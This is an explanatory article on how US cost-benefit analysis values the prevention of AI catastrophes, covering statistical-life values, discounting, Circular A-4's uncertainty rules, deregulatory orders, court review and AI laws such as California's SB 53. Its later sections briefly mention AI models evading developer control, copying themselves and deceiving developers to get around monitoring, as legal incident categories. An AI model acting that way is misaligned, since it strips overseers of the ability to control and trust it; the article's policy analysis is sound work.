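# Catastrophe probabilities in the cost-benefit analysis of AI regulation

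## How cost-benefit analysis values the prevention of a catastrophe

Cost-benefit analysis evaluates a policy by comparing its total costs with its total benefits, measured in money where possible. US federal agencies have had to do this for some of their most economically important regulations since the 1970s, and many other governments have similar requirements. The method suits hazards with records of past harm. For example, an agency that wants stronger car roofs can count the people who die in rollover crashes each year and estimate how many a stronger roof would save.

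Agencies have no such record for some proposed rules on artificial intelligence (AI). The main purpose of these rules is to make a catastrophe less likely, for example a biological attack planned with an AI system's help, or an accident in which developers lose control of a very capable system. Suppose an agency wants AI developers to test their most capable models for dangerous abilities before release. It can estimate the costs, such as testers' salaries, computing time and income lost to delay. The main benefit, a lower chance of disaster, is harder to estimate because the agency has no yearly count of AI catastrophes and no before-and-after comparison to show what testing achieves.

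### What the agency writes and who reviews it

A regulatory impact analysis sets out the expected costs and benefits of a proposed rule and its alternatives. Agency staff write it, sometimes with outside help. In October 2026, for example, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) produced its *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Additional Reconsideration Standards of Performance*, on emission rules for oil and gas sites. Staff of its air office prepared the document with data and analysis from a contractor, SC&A. The chapters cover the industry, compliance costs, emissions, health effects and a final comparison of costs and benefits, with projections to 2050.

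Today the duty to write such an analysis comes mainly from Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton issued in 1993. Most agencies must assess the costs and benefits of every "significant" rule and send the assessment to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews significant federal rules. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Federal Agency Rulemaking* (2024), a rule is significant if it may:

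- have an annual effect on the economy above a dollar threshold, or do material harm to the economy, a sector of it, jobs, the environment, public health or safety, or other levels of government;
- conflict with the work of another agency;
- materially change the budgetary effect of grants, fees, loans or entitlements;
- raise legal or policy issues that bear on the President's priorities or the order's own principles.

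Only rules in the first group need a full analysis, in which the agency quantifies, as far as it can, the costs and benefits of the rule and of reasonable alternatives. President Biden raised the threshold for that group from $100 million to $200 million in 2023. President Trump revoked Biden's order, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review*, and OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026), a list of rules awaiting review in July, again gives the threshold as $100 million. The government's 2026 agenda contains 345 rules of that size, up from 243 in the previous agenda, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Regulatory Costberg is melting* (2026). The institute, a free-market advocacy group, attributes the rise to deregulation, which often requires agencies to write new rules.

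A testing rule for a handful of AI developers might cost them less than $100 million a year. It would probably still be significant because of the policy issues it raised, but the agency would have to write only the shorter assessment. However, benefits also count toward a rule's effect on the economy, so the rule could exceed the $100 million threshold if the agency claimed it would prevent a catastrophe.

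The agency submits its analysis to OIRA twice, with the proposed rule and again with the final one. *Speeding Up Deregulation*, by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that OIRA coordinates comments from other agencies before publication. Crews (2026) estimates in *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* that the review typically takes about two and a half months. OIRA is part of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), whose Circular A-4 guides agencies on regulatory analysis. OMB issued the circular in 2003. In a 2004 memorandum, it told agencies that its analysts were checking their work against the circular and that it might return a rule whose analysis fell short. OMB revised the circular in November 2023. Robinson, a Harvard specialist in regulatory analysis, notes that the Trump administration rescinded the revision in January 2025. The 2003 text is back in force.

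OIRA's primer for agencies, *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, describes the test as a "reasoned determination that the benefits justify the costs", to the extent the law permits and with an allowance for benefits that are hard to quantify. This is looser than requiring measured benefits to exceed measured costs. The Congressional Research Service also describes cost-benefit analysis as one input among several, beside the statute and the administration's priorities. Those priorities can weigh heavily. President Trump, for example, left Executive Order 12866 in place but told agencies to repeal ten existing rules for each new one. The Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* treats this as a substantial change to how the order works.

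An agency may lawfully propose an AI rule without putting a dollar figure on the rule's main benefit. Its table would then show a number for the costs and a description of the benefit, so a reader who looked only at the total would see a loss. OIRA warns that a net-benefit estimate can mislead when it omits important effects.

### Pricing a small cut in the risk of death

US agencies use the value of a statistical life (VSL) to assess rules that save lives. The VSL is the total amount people would pay for small reductions in risk that add up to one expected death avoided. EPA gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay $100 to lower their own risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. On average, one fewer of them would die that year, and they would pay $10 million in total, so the VSL is $10 million.

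Circular A-4 illustrates the next step with a rule that cuts the annual risk of death by one in a million for each of 2 million people. The rule saves two statistical lives a year (2,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 2). At $10 million each, the benefit is $20 million a year. Nobody can say who the two people are. The $10 million is scaled up from the price of small changes in risk, and is not what anyone would pay to escape certain death.

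The value of a statistical life (VSL) depends on what people are willing to pay to reduce their risk of death. In an example from the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* (2010), 100,000 people each offer $50 for a reduction in risk that would prevent one expected death among them, so the VSL is $5 million. Agencies can also decline to price health effects. Feldscher (2026), in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*, reports that EPA is dropping its longstanding practice of pricing them when it sets air pollution limits.

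The same arithmetic values a million deaths in a catastrophe at $10 trillion. This treats one disaster that kills a million people as equal to a million separate fatal accidents. It leaves out destroyed property and lost output, which the agency would have to add. It also leaves out the damage to a society that loses so many people at once, which is much harder to price. OIRA tells agencies to focus on benefits to US citizens and residents and to report effects abroad separately, so the main total might exclude most of the harm from a worldwide disaster.

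### Expected value and discounting

The expected value of an uncertain loss is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. If several outcomes are possible, the analyst adds up the results for each. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $10 trillion thus has an expected value of $10 billion. For common hazards, the expected value is close to the actual loss in a typical year because many separate accidents average out. With a catastrophe like the one in this example, the actual loss will be either zero or about $10 trillion, not $10 billion. An agency can still use the $10 billion figure to compare a remote disaster with the certain cost of compliance.

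Discounting converts a future benefit into its present value. A benefit of B dollars that arrives in t years is worth B ÷ (1 + r)^t today, where r is the yearly discount rate. Circular A-4 requires agencies to use both 3% and 7%, according to OIRA's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*. At those rates, a benefit of $1 billion thirty years away is worth about $412 million or $131 million today. At 2%, the default in the 2023 revision according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, it would be worth $552 million. Higher rates therefore weaken the case for rules with distant benefits, as the Environmental Data & Governance Initiative's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* points out for climate rules. For AI rules, the effect of discounting depends largely on when the danger is expected. A benefit three years away keeps about 92% of its value at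 3% and 82% at 7%, so the choice of rate matters little to an analyst who expects a catastrophe soon.

### The benefit of a rule that lowers the risk

With these pieces, the value of preventing a catastrophe comes down to one formula:

expected benefit = (risk without the rule − risk with the rule) × loss

The risk without the rule is the baseline risk: the probability of the catastrophe over a stated period if the agency does not adopt the rule. The difference inside the brackets is the risk reduction. It is often easier to think of it as a product:

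risk reduction = baseline risk × share of that risk the rule removes

If each death is valued at $10 million, a disaster that killed a million people would be a loss of $10 trillion. If the baseline risk of this disaster over ten years is 1 in 1,000, a testing rule that removed a tenth of the risk would reduce the probability by 1 in 10,000. The expected benefit over the ten years would be $1 billion, before discounting. The statistical-life method gives the same answer, because the rule would prevent an expected 100 deaths at the same value per death.

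All the probabilities in this example are invented. The table varies them and keeps the loss at $10 trillion.

| Baseline risk over ten years | Share the rule removes | Risk reduction | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 1 in 100,000 | $100 million |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 | $100 million |
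| 1 in 100 | 0% | none | $0 |

A tenfold higher baseline risk can go with a smaller benefit if the rule does little to reduce that risk. Even if an agency knew that the risk of an AI catastrophe was exactly 1 in 100, it would not know whether its testing rule was worth $1 billion or nothing. It would know only the upper limit of the benefit, here $100 billion, because no rule can remove more than the whole baseline risk. To estimate the benefit itself, the agency would need evidence about how often the tests find a dangerous ability and what developers do in response. Without such evidence, it can use break-even analysis, which works backwards from the rule's costs to the risk reduction needed to justify them. Circular A-4 has further rules for uncertain probabilities.

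The baseline risk is a forecast. OIRA defines a baseline as the agency's best assessment of the world without the action, including how that world will change. For AI, this includes the progress of the technology, the testing that developers would do anyway and the rules that other governments will pass. If most developers already run the tests, the baseline risk is lower and the rule can reduce it by less. A steady risk of 0.1% a year comes to about 1% over ten years, so a probability can be used in the formula only if its period is stated.

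A rule can also increase the risk, in which case the share it removes is negative. OIRA asks agencies to look for countervailing risks, which are new harms that a rule causes, and gives the example of fuel-economy standards that make light trucks less safe. A testing rule might similarly slow down careful developers and let careless ones take the lead. If that raised the total risk, the rule's expected benefit would be negative.

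An agency usually needs to estimate more than one risk reduction. OIRA expects it to compare its preferred option with at least one stricter and one weaker version, and to analyze distinct provisions separately. A rule that combined testing, protection against theft and incident reports would need an estimate for each part and for each level of strictness. A published probability of catastrophe would be the same in all of these calculations, so it can't be used to distinguish between the options.

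### A forecast of catastrophe and the effect of one rule

People discussing AI risk often fail to distinguish between the overall probability of a catastrophe, its probability under a particular policy, and the effect of a single rule.

The overall probability of an AI catastrophe is an average of the risk under each possible government policy, weighted by how likely that policy is. For example, a forecaster might put the risk at 3% if governments leave AI alone and at 1% if they regulate it strictly. If the forecaster thinks the two policies are equally likely, the overall figure is 2%. A colleague who thinks regulation makes no difference might put the risk at 2% under either policy, and would then report the same overall figure despite disagreeing about whether regulation has any benefit.

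The useful figures for a cost-benefit analysis are the probabilities under each policy, but a single policy may combine many rules. The first forecaster's strict regulation might consist of a dozen rules that together lower the probability from 3% to 1%. An agency proposing one of them cannot credit it with the whole reduction, or simply with a twelfth, because each rule's effect depends on which others are in force. If testing and outside audits would catch the same dangerous model, audits add little once testing is required. Other rules are more effective together. For example, a duty to test may achieve little until some authority can stop the release of a model that fails.

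The phrase "the risk if governments regulate strictly" can also mislead. Governments may regulate hardest when the danger is most obvious, so catastrophes could be more common under strict rules than under lax ones even if every rule helped, much as death rates are higher in hospitals than in hotels. The agency's formula instead compares the risk in the same world with and without the rule. An agency that consulted experts would have to ask them for both probabilities, for the same disaster over the same period, with only the rule changed.

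## What US guidance requires when probabilities are uncertain

Under Circular A-4, an agency should give explicit probabilities when it can estimate them, and this requirement is strictest for rules with effects of $1 billion a year or more. If the science is too uncertain, the agency may describe several scenarios without giving their probabilities. An agency proposing an AI testing rule could therefore submit a complete analysis that gives no probability of catastrophe, but it would have to justify the omission.

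### Three levels of analysis

The 2003 circular has a section called "Treatment of Uncertainty", which sets out three approaches of increasing complexity.

| Approach | What the agency does | Example for an AI testing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Qualitative disclosure | Describes the main uncertainties in its data and results | Explains that nobody knows how often the tests would miss a dangerous ability |
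| Sensitivity analysis | Recalculates the result with other plausible inputs | Shows the net benefit if testing removes 1%, 10% or 50% of the risk |
| Formal probabilistic analysis | Gives each uncertain input a probability distribution (its possible values and how likely each is) and combines them | Reports the average net benefit and a range that covers 90% of the simulated results |

For a rule with annual benefits or costs between $100 million and $1 billion, the agency can choose among these approaches. OMB expects more rigor as the stakes rise, especially when net benefits are close to zero, but accepts simpler methods if they suffice to show that the conclusion is robust.

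An agency must conduct a formal probabilistic analysis when a rule's annual economic effects exceed $1 billion. *OMB's Circular No. A-4, New Guidelines for the Conduct of Regulatory Analysis*, Graham's 2004 memorandum to agencies, lists this requirement among the significant changes from earlier guidance.

Benefits count toward the $1 billion threshold, as they do toward the $100 million one, so even a cheap AI rule could reach it. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, an agency that claimed its rule would lower the yearly probability by 1 in 10,000 would be claiming $1 billion a year in benefits. It would then have to formally analyze the number it was least able to support. The agency could stay below the threshold by describing the same benefit only in words, which gives agencies a reason not to quantify.

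### Expert judgment, averages and worst cases

The lack of an accident record does not by itself excuse an agency from estimating a probability. OMB recommends expert elicitation to fill important gaps in a formal analysis. It mentions the Delphi method, in which specialists give estimates anonymously, see the group's answers and revise their own. The analyst can use the resulting distributions in a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a value for each uncertain input, calculates the net benefit and repeats this thousands of times to produce a distribution of results.

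OMB warns that simulation software often treats inputs as independent. That could badly distort an analysis of AI risk. Suppose ten experts put the baseline risk anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, but all agree that testing would cut it by a tenth. If the software takes the risk without testing from one expert and the risk with testing from another, many runs will show testing making a catastrophe more likely, which none of the ten believes. The analyst can avoid this by taking both figures from the same expert in each run.

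Agencies should normally assume that society is risk neutral, meaning it cares only about the average outcome. A risk-neutral government would pay as much to avoid a sure loss of $1 billion as to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $10 trillion. Many people would pay more to avoid the small chance of the huge loss, just as they pay more for insurance than they expect to claim. The 2003 text lets an agency depart from risk neutrality if it explains why.

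An agency usually can't rely on a worst-case analysis. OMB objects that it leaves out the rest of the distribution and can't be used to calculate expected net benefits. It also biases the comparison of benefits and costs if the costs are average estimates. Suppose the highest estimate of a rule's risk reduction is 1 in 1,000 and the average is 1 in 10,000. If the catastrophe would cause a $10 trillion loss, the rule's benefit is $10 billion with the highest estimate and $1 billion with the average. A rule that cost $5 billion would pass only with the highest estimate. The agency can still show the worst case as one result among several.

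### When an agency can leave the probability out

The circular's main concession is that an agency need not quantify how likely each scenario is when scientific uncertainty is so large that the agency can only present "discrete alternative scenarios". OMB's example is an environmental effect on which there are few studies, with widely different results. The agency should still add any information that helps readers judge which scenario is most likely. OMB also warns that estimates "cannot be more precise than their most uncertain component."

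OMB does not explain how this concession fits with the strict duty for rules above $1 billion, but its wording allows both. Agencies with rules of that size "should try to provide some estimate" of the distribution of benefits and costs, and must give expected values whenever they can quantify the distributions. A sensible reading is that agencies should provide probabilities by default and need a reason to omit one.

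An agency can apply this test to each input separately. It could probably survey developers to get a distribution for the costs of AI testing. It could also measure how often the tests detect dangerous abilities that researchers have deliberately given to a model. If it cannot defend a distribution for the baseline risk, it can use scenarios for that input alone.

Suppose the rule costs $1.5 billion over ten years and removes a tenth of the risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe. Before discounting, its net benefit would be −$1.4 billion if the baseline risk over those years is 1 in 10,000, −$500 million if it is 1 in 1,000, and $8.5 billion if it is 1 in 100. The agency could report all three results, with the evidence for each baseline. It could also include a simple break-even analysis showing that the rule's benefits exceed its costs only if the baseline risk is above 0.15%.

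If the agency has grounds for weighting the three estimates, for instance from an expert elicitation, it should use those weights and say where they came from. Otherwise, it should not average them. Equal weights would give a net benefit of $2.2 billion, which looks like an expected value but depends on weights that nobody has justified.

Scenarios leave the agency a lot of discretion. *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Farber 2022) criticizes the circular for giving no guidance on how to construct them or use the results. An agency could choose three frightening scenarios or three mild ones, depending on whether it wanted to regulate. The paper, published by the Institute for Law & AI, gives runaway AI as an example of a catastrophe whose likelihood is difficult or impossible to quantify because nothing like it has happened before.

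If uncertainty could reverse the analysis's conclusion, OMB wants agencies to consider further research before they write the rule. An agency that goes ahead without it should explain why the research would cost more than the information is worth, and can count the harm from delay as part of that cost.

### What changed in 2023

OMB's April 2023 draft revision included a footnote on catastrophic risk that encouraged analysts to consider whether a rule involving such a risk might impose costs on future generations. It also advised agencies to try several models when they were unsure which was right, and noted that delay can be especially costly when a rule protects against irreversible harm.

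Winter, Van Ardsale and Frazier (2023), in *LawAI’s thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis*, welcomed these additions but wanted more. The draft directed agencies to cover all "important" effects that were "likely" to result from a rule. They asked OMB to clarify that this wording included catastrophes of very low probability, because an agency could read it as permission to ignore them. They also complained that most of the advice on choosing between models appeared only in a footnote.

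The revision gave agencies more room to depart from risk neutrality. It discussed certainty equivalents, the fixed sums that people would consider as good or as bad as a gamble. If people would pay $3 billion to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion loss, an agency could use $3 billion instead of the expected loss of $1 billion. The agency would still need to know the probability and how much people dislike the risk.

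Other parts of the revision could have had a larger effect on the estimated benefits of preventing a catastrophe. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that OMB's final text lowered the default discount rate and recommended a global point of view. About 4% of the world's people live in the United States. If a disaster killed the same share of people in every country and the agency valued each death equally, counting deaths abroad would multiply the benefit of preventing it by about 24.

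Economists who reviewed the draft for OMB had mixed views. In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, Cordes (2026) supported an update, with some caveats. In *Advice on Guidance*, Glenn Blomquist, a former president of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis, wanted better guidance without fundamental changes that would make it less clear and less useful to decision makers.

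Several reviewers objected to the draft's single default discount rate of 1.7%. The Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis' *Ignored Peer Consensus on A-4* (2024) collects their comments. Cary Coglianese warned that one rate would give "a false sense of precision", Joseph Aldy preferred several rates to convey the uncertainty, and Blomquist asked for at least one alternative because some people face much higher rates. OMB raised the default to 2% in the final version. The reviewers were discussing discount rates, but a single probability of catastrophe can hide disagreement in the same way.

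The revision lasted less than fifteen months. President Trump's order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) directed OMB to revoke it, along with its appendices and supporting documents, so agencies returned to the older advice on uncertainty.

### Deregulatory orders since 2025

The same order introduced the ten-for-one repeal requirement. According to *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (Clark, 2025), it covers significant rules and guidance documents that impose any net cost. The agency must find ten rules to repeal and offset the new rule's cost with the savings from repeals. From the 2026 fiscal year, each agency also has a cap on the total cost of its new rules after subtracting those savings.

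Benefits do not count toward these offsets. If a testing rule costs developers $80 million a year, the agency must find $80 million of savings, whether the rule prevents an expected ten deaths or ten thousand. President Trump's first administration used a similar system that required two repeals for each new rule and limited costs. The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025) argues that this earlier system essentially discarded the benefit-cost framework of the previous 36 years.

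Executive Order 12866 still formally requires agencies to weigh both benefits and costs, as Clark, then OIRA's acting head, told them. A new AI rule therefore has to pass the ordinary cost-benefit test and also fit within the agency's cost limit. Agencies must weigh benefits when they repeal rules too, so an agency that wanted to abolish an AI testing rule would have to consider how much the risk would rise.

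An AI rule might be exempt from the offset requirement on national security grounds, but Clark sets two conditions. The cost-benefit analysis must show that improved national or homeland security is the rule's primary direct benefit. If the rule is legally binding, OIRA and the agency must also agree that there is "good cause" to skip the usual public notice and comment. A rule against AI-assisted biological attacks might meet the first condition, but the second would be hard to meet unless the danger was urgent.

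Agencies issued few costly rules in 2026. The American Action Forum's *Week in Regulation* (2026) counted four regulatory rules that year, with costs of about $41.6 billion, against 22 deregulatory ones. Rules for which agencies claimed an exemption had added another $508 million. An agency can still issue an expensive rule, but it needs a favorable analysis and either the White House's support or a good claim to an exemption.

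OIRA review now also covers independent regulators, such as the Federal Trade Commission, which have some legal protection from presidential control and used to be largely outside the review process. OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) gave them until April 21, 2025 to comply fully with Executive Order 12866. If the commission wrote a rule on AI testing, it would have to send the rule to OIRA.

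In October 2025, OMB issued a memorandum to speed up deregulation, though it does not have the force of law. It set a presumptive 28-day deadline for OIRA to review deregulatory actions, the National Law Review reports, compared with a typical two and a half months for rules in general. According to Morgan Lewis, it also encourages agencies to use legal exemptions from lengthy procedures and reduces consultation with affected groups. Outside experts might therefore have little time to challenge an agency's estimate of the risk from repealing an AI rule.

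OMB does not appear to have published a newer text on uncertainty by early December 2026. The cost-benefit mandate was still in use a few weeks earlier, when Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center argued for exempting tax and transfer rules. *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck, 2026) quotes their complaint that the required analysis ignores the distributional and fiscal goals of such rules.

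### Who must comply and what courts can do

Executive Order 12866 and Circular A-4 apply to federal agencies when they write rules. Congress or a state legislature can require AI testing by law without estimating any probability. Diplomats can negotiate an AI treaty, and companies can make voluntary commitments, without a regulatory impact analysis. However, if Congress leaves the details of a law to an agency, the agency will normally have to analyze the rules it writes. The executive order exempts rules on military and foreign affairs, but not rules on exports of non-defense goods, which would include most AI chips.

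A developer can't sue an agency just for ignoring Circular A-4, because the executive order creates no rights that private parties can enforce in court. But Livermore (2022) explains in *Catastrophic Risk Review* that the agency's cost-benefit analysis still becomes part of the record judges examine when someone challenges the rule. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, judges can strike down a rule that is "arbitrary or capricious". In *National Association of Home Builders v. EPA* (2012), a federal appeals court held that a serious flaw in a cost-benefit analysis can make a rule unreasonable if the agency relied on that analysis. A court can cancel the rule or send it back to the agency for more work, sometimes leaving it in force in the meantime.

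A court may also object if an agency gives an uncertain benefit no value. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2008), the agency had put no dollar value on the carbon emissions that its fuel-economy standards would prevent, because published estimates varied widely. The court accepted that the estimates covered a range but held that the value was "certainly not zero", and it sent the rule back to the agency.

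Advocates of stronger AI rules could use this case against an agency that valued preventing a catastrophe at zero. The comparison is imperfect, because the fuel-economy agency could choose from published estimates of climate damage. An agency that explained why it could not defend any figure for AI, and gave the benefit real weight in its decision, would be in a stronger position than one that entered zero.

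### Proposals for guidance on catastrophic risk

In *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (Legal Planet, 2022), Farber proposes wording that would replace the brief passage on scenarios with a fuller procedure. Agencies would have to consider catastrophic outcomes, even if they seemed unlikely, as long as credible scientific evidence supported the analysis and it was not "pure conjecture". They would consult OMB about methods and, at a minimum, describe alternative scenarios. Farber also suggests that agencies standardize their scenarios where possible. For AI, this would make rules easier to compare and limit each agency's ability to pick the scenarios that suited it.

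Farber took the wording from federal regulations on environmental impact statements, partly because agencies and courts already knew how to apply it. The White House withdrew those regulations in 2025, so that advantage is now smaller. The proposal would also leave agencies to decide how much evidence is needed to treat an AI catastrophe as credible rather than conjectural, and much of the disagreement is about that question.

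Winter and colleagues wanted OMB to set a minimum time frame for the analysis, so that agencies could not ignore long-run effects, and to consider a discount rate of zero for irreversible harms. They also argued that any rule that might raise or lower catastrophic risk should receive the full analysis, whatever the rule costs. An AI testing rule that fell below the $100 million threshold would then be covered. The agency would have to examine the risk in more depth, though the requirement would not give it a probability.

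Livermore thinks better methods would achieve little on their own, because OIRA mostly reacts to rules that agencies have already chosen to write. If no agency proposes an AI rule, nobody has to calculate the cost of doing nothing. Courts do not correct this, since they generally will not overturn a rule on the ground that the agency could have done more good by working on something else. Livermore argues that this matters especially for catastrophic risks, because government inaction is more likely to increase them than an unwise rule is.

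As a remedy, Livermore proposes a Catastrophic Risk Review led by OIRA. Staff from OIRA and other agencies would look across the government for measures whose benefits justify their costs, with at least one round of public comment. They could recommend research funding or new laws as well as regulations. Livermore cites two precedents. Under President George W. Bush, OIRA sent "prompt letters" urging agencies to act on neglected problems, and under President Obama, agencies reviewed their existing rules and found substantial savings.

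Livermore acknowledges that OIRA would need more money and staff for this. It would also have as much trouble as any other agency estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe. But it could do the work once for the whole government, and could compare spending on AI safety with spending on pandemics or asteroids. Livermore believes that some available measures against catastrophic risks, including those from advanced AI, would already pass a cost-benefit test under existing methods. A review could check whether each measure does.

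## What AI laws and official impact assessments have used instead of a probability

Governments have proposed or passed several measures against AI catastrophes, and have usually described the danger in words. Legislators, who can pass a law without a regulatory impact analysis, have defined a catastrophe by its size and required the risk to be "foreseeable", "material" or "imminent", without saying how probable that is.

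### Impact assessments of AI rules

The European Commission published an impact assessment with its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal's main requirements applied to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Commission estimated that meeting them would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average system priced at about €170,000, and that verification could add €3,000 to €7,500. It described the benefits mostly in words, listing fewer threats to safety and fundamental rights, more trust in AI and one set of rules across the EU. It did not estimate the probability of a catastrophe, a danger the proposal did not address.

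The 2021 assessment did not cover the duties for the most capable general-purpose models, because the EU added them during later negotiations. These duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the final Act defines partly by "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety and society. A model normally falls into this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Officials can check that number before any harm occurs, but it doesn't measure the probability of a catastrophe.

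The closest US counterpart to the testing rule in the earlier examples is a reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*. It would have required developers of the most powerful models to report every quarter on their training plans, their protections against theft and the results of their safety tests. Those results would have covered whether a model could copy itself, and whether it made it easier to build biological weapons or to find and exploit software flaws.

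In its rationale for the rule, the department gave no probability of an attack or accident, with or without the reports. It argued that the government needed the information to judge whether models were reliable and secure enough for the defense industry, and whether to invest in countering dangerous abilities. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which wrote the rule, called the information "vital" for making sure the technology was safe and hard to misuse.

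A report reduces risk only if somebody acts on it. Suppose a dangerous model exists, the reports have a 1 in 5 chance of revealing it, the government acts on half of such warnings, and its action prevents the catastrophe half the time. The rule then removes 5% of the risk (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5). If the baseline risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, the reports have an expected benefit of $500 million. The department would have needed evidence for each of these numbers. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal, before the department had issued a final rule.

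In January 2024, Commerce had proposed a related rule that would have required US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with malicious cyber activity. The duty to report would have depended on whether a model could help with such activity, not on how likely anyone was to use it for that purpose.

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued an interim rule that changed the export controls on advanced AI chips and added controls on the weights, or learned parameters, of some closed models. Congress has exempted export controls from the public-comment and judicial-review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, so a chip company can't use that act to have such a rule struck down as arbitrary or capricious. This removes one of the main pressures on an agency to explain its reasoning.

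The department announced in 2025 that it would rescind the chip rule and would not enforce it in the meantime, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) reports that a follow-on rule went to OIRA for White House review in February 2026.

### Defining a catastrophe by its size

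California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's most advanced models will "materially contribute" to a sufficiently large harm. The harm must be the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. It must also come from a single incident in which a model does one of the following:

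- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act originally used the term "critical harm", with a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaces this with California's definition almost word for word, including "foreseeable and material risk" and "more than fifty people". The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

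These thresholds are low compared with the $10 trillion disaster in the earlier examples. At $10 million per life, 51 deaths are a loss of $510 million. The two laws count both a loss of that size and the $10 trillion disaster as catastrophes, so the probability of a catastrophe in the legal sense would be a poor input to a cost-benefit analysis. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a $1 billion cyberattack and a separate 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster. The probability of at least one legal catastrophe is about 10%, almost all of it from the cyberattack, but the larger disaster accounts for $10 billion of the $10.1 billion expected loss.

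The single-incident requirement excludes harms that are large only in total. If criminals used a model in a thousand frauds of $5 million each, the total loss would be $5 billion, but no single fraud would reach the threshold.

### What the words do in place of a number

Neither state defines "foreseeable" or "material". In ordinary legal use, a harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person could have anticipated it. This excludes dangers that nobody could have imagined, but not rare ones. A plane crash is foreseeable on every flight, for example, although very few flights crash. "Material" means roughly that the risk is large enough to matter to a decision. It comes closer than "foreseeable" to setting a minimum probability, because it excludes remote possibilities. Whether a risk is material can also depend on the size of the harm. A 1 in 10,000 chance might be immaterial for a $1 billion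 loss but material for a $10 trillion one.

Courts have occasionally attached numbers to such words. In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the Supreme Court considered a limit on workers' exposure to benzene, which causes leukemia. Under the lead opinion, the regulator had to find a "significant" risk before setting a limit. In the opinion's examples, a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer was clearly not significant, but a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death significant. The federal workplace safety agency has since used 1 in 1,000 over a working life as a benchmark. But it can estimate such risks from studies of exposed workers and laboratory animals, and nobody has equivalent data on AI catastrophes.

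In practice, developers are the first to interpret the words in the California and New York laws. Each large developer must describe how it sets and assesses the thresholds at which a model's abilities "could pose a catastrophic risk". It must also publish summaries of its assessments when it releases a model, but it can describe a risk as low without giving a probability. A false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk breaks the law only if it is material, and the law excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A prosecutor would therefore find it hard to punish a developer for an optimistic but defensible judgment.

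Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes the California law for providing no systematic way to check whether developers follow their own plans. The advocacy group expects enforcement to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year to the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers, but this duty doesn't extend to the definition of catastrophic risk.

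The laws could eventually make probabilities easier to estimate. Developers must report "critical safety incidents". These include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". California must publish anonymized summaries of incidents every year from 2027, and New York from 2028. A count of near misses would give analysts better evidence than they have now, though it would not give them the probability of a catastrophe.

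### The October 2026 draft federal bill

A vague definition matters more when it determines whether the government can stop a model than when it determines only what a developer must disclose. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill and reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been circulating it in Congress. Anthropic confirmed that the bill represented its published policy proposals, in a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026).

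Under a bill that Anthropic has reportedly pitched to lawmakers, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) lists the qualifying causes: a biological weapon, a model evading its developer's controls, or a cyberattack. The bill uses the same harm thresholds as the state laws, but it requires the risk to be "imminent" rather than "material".

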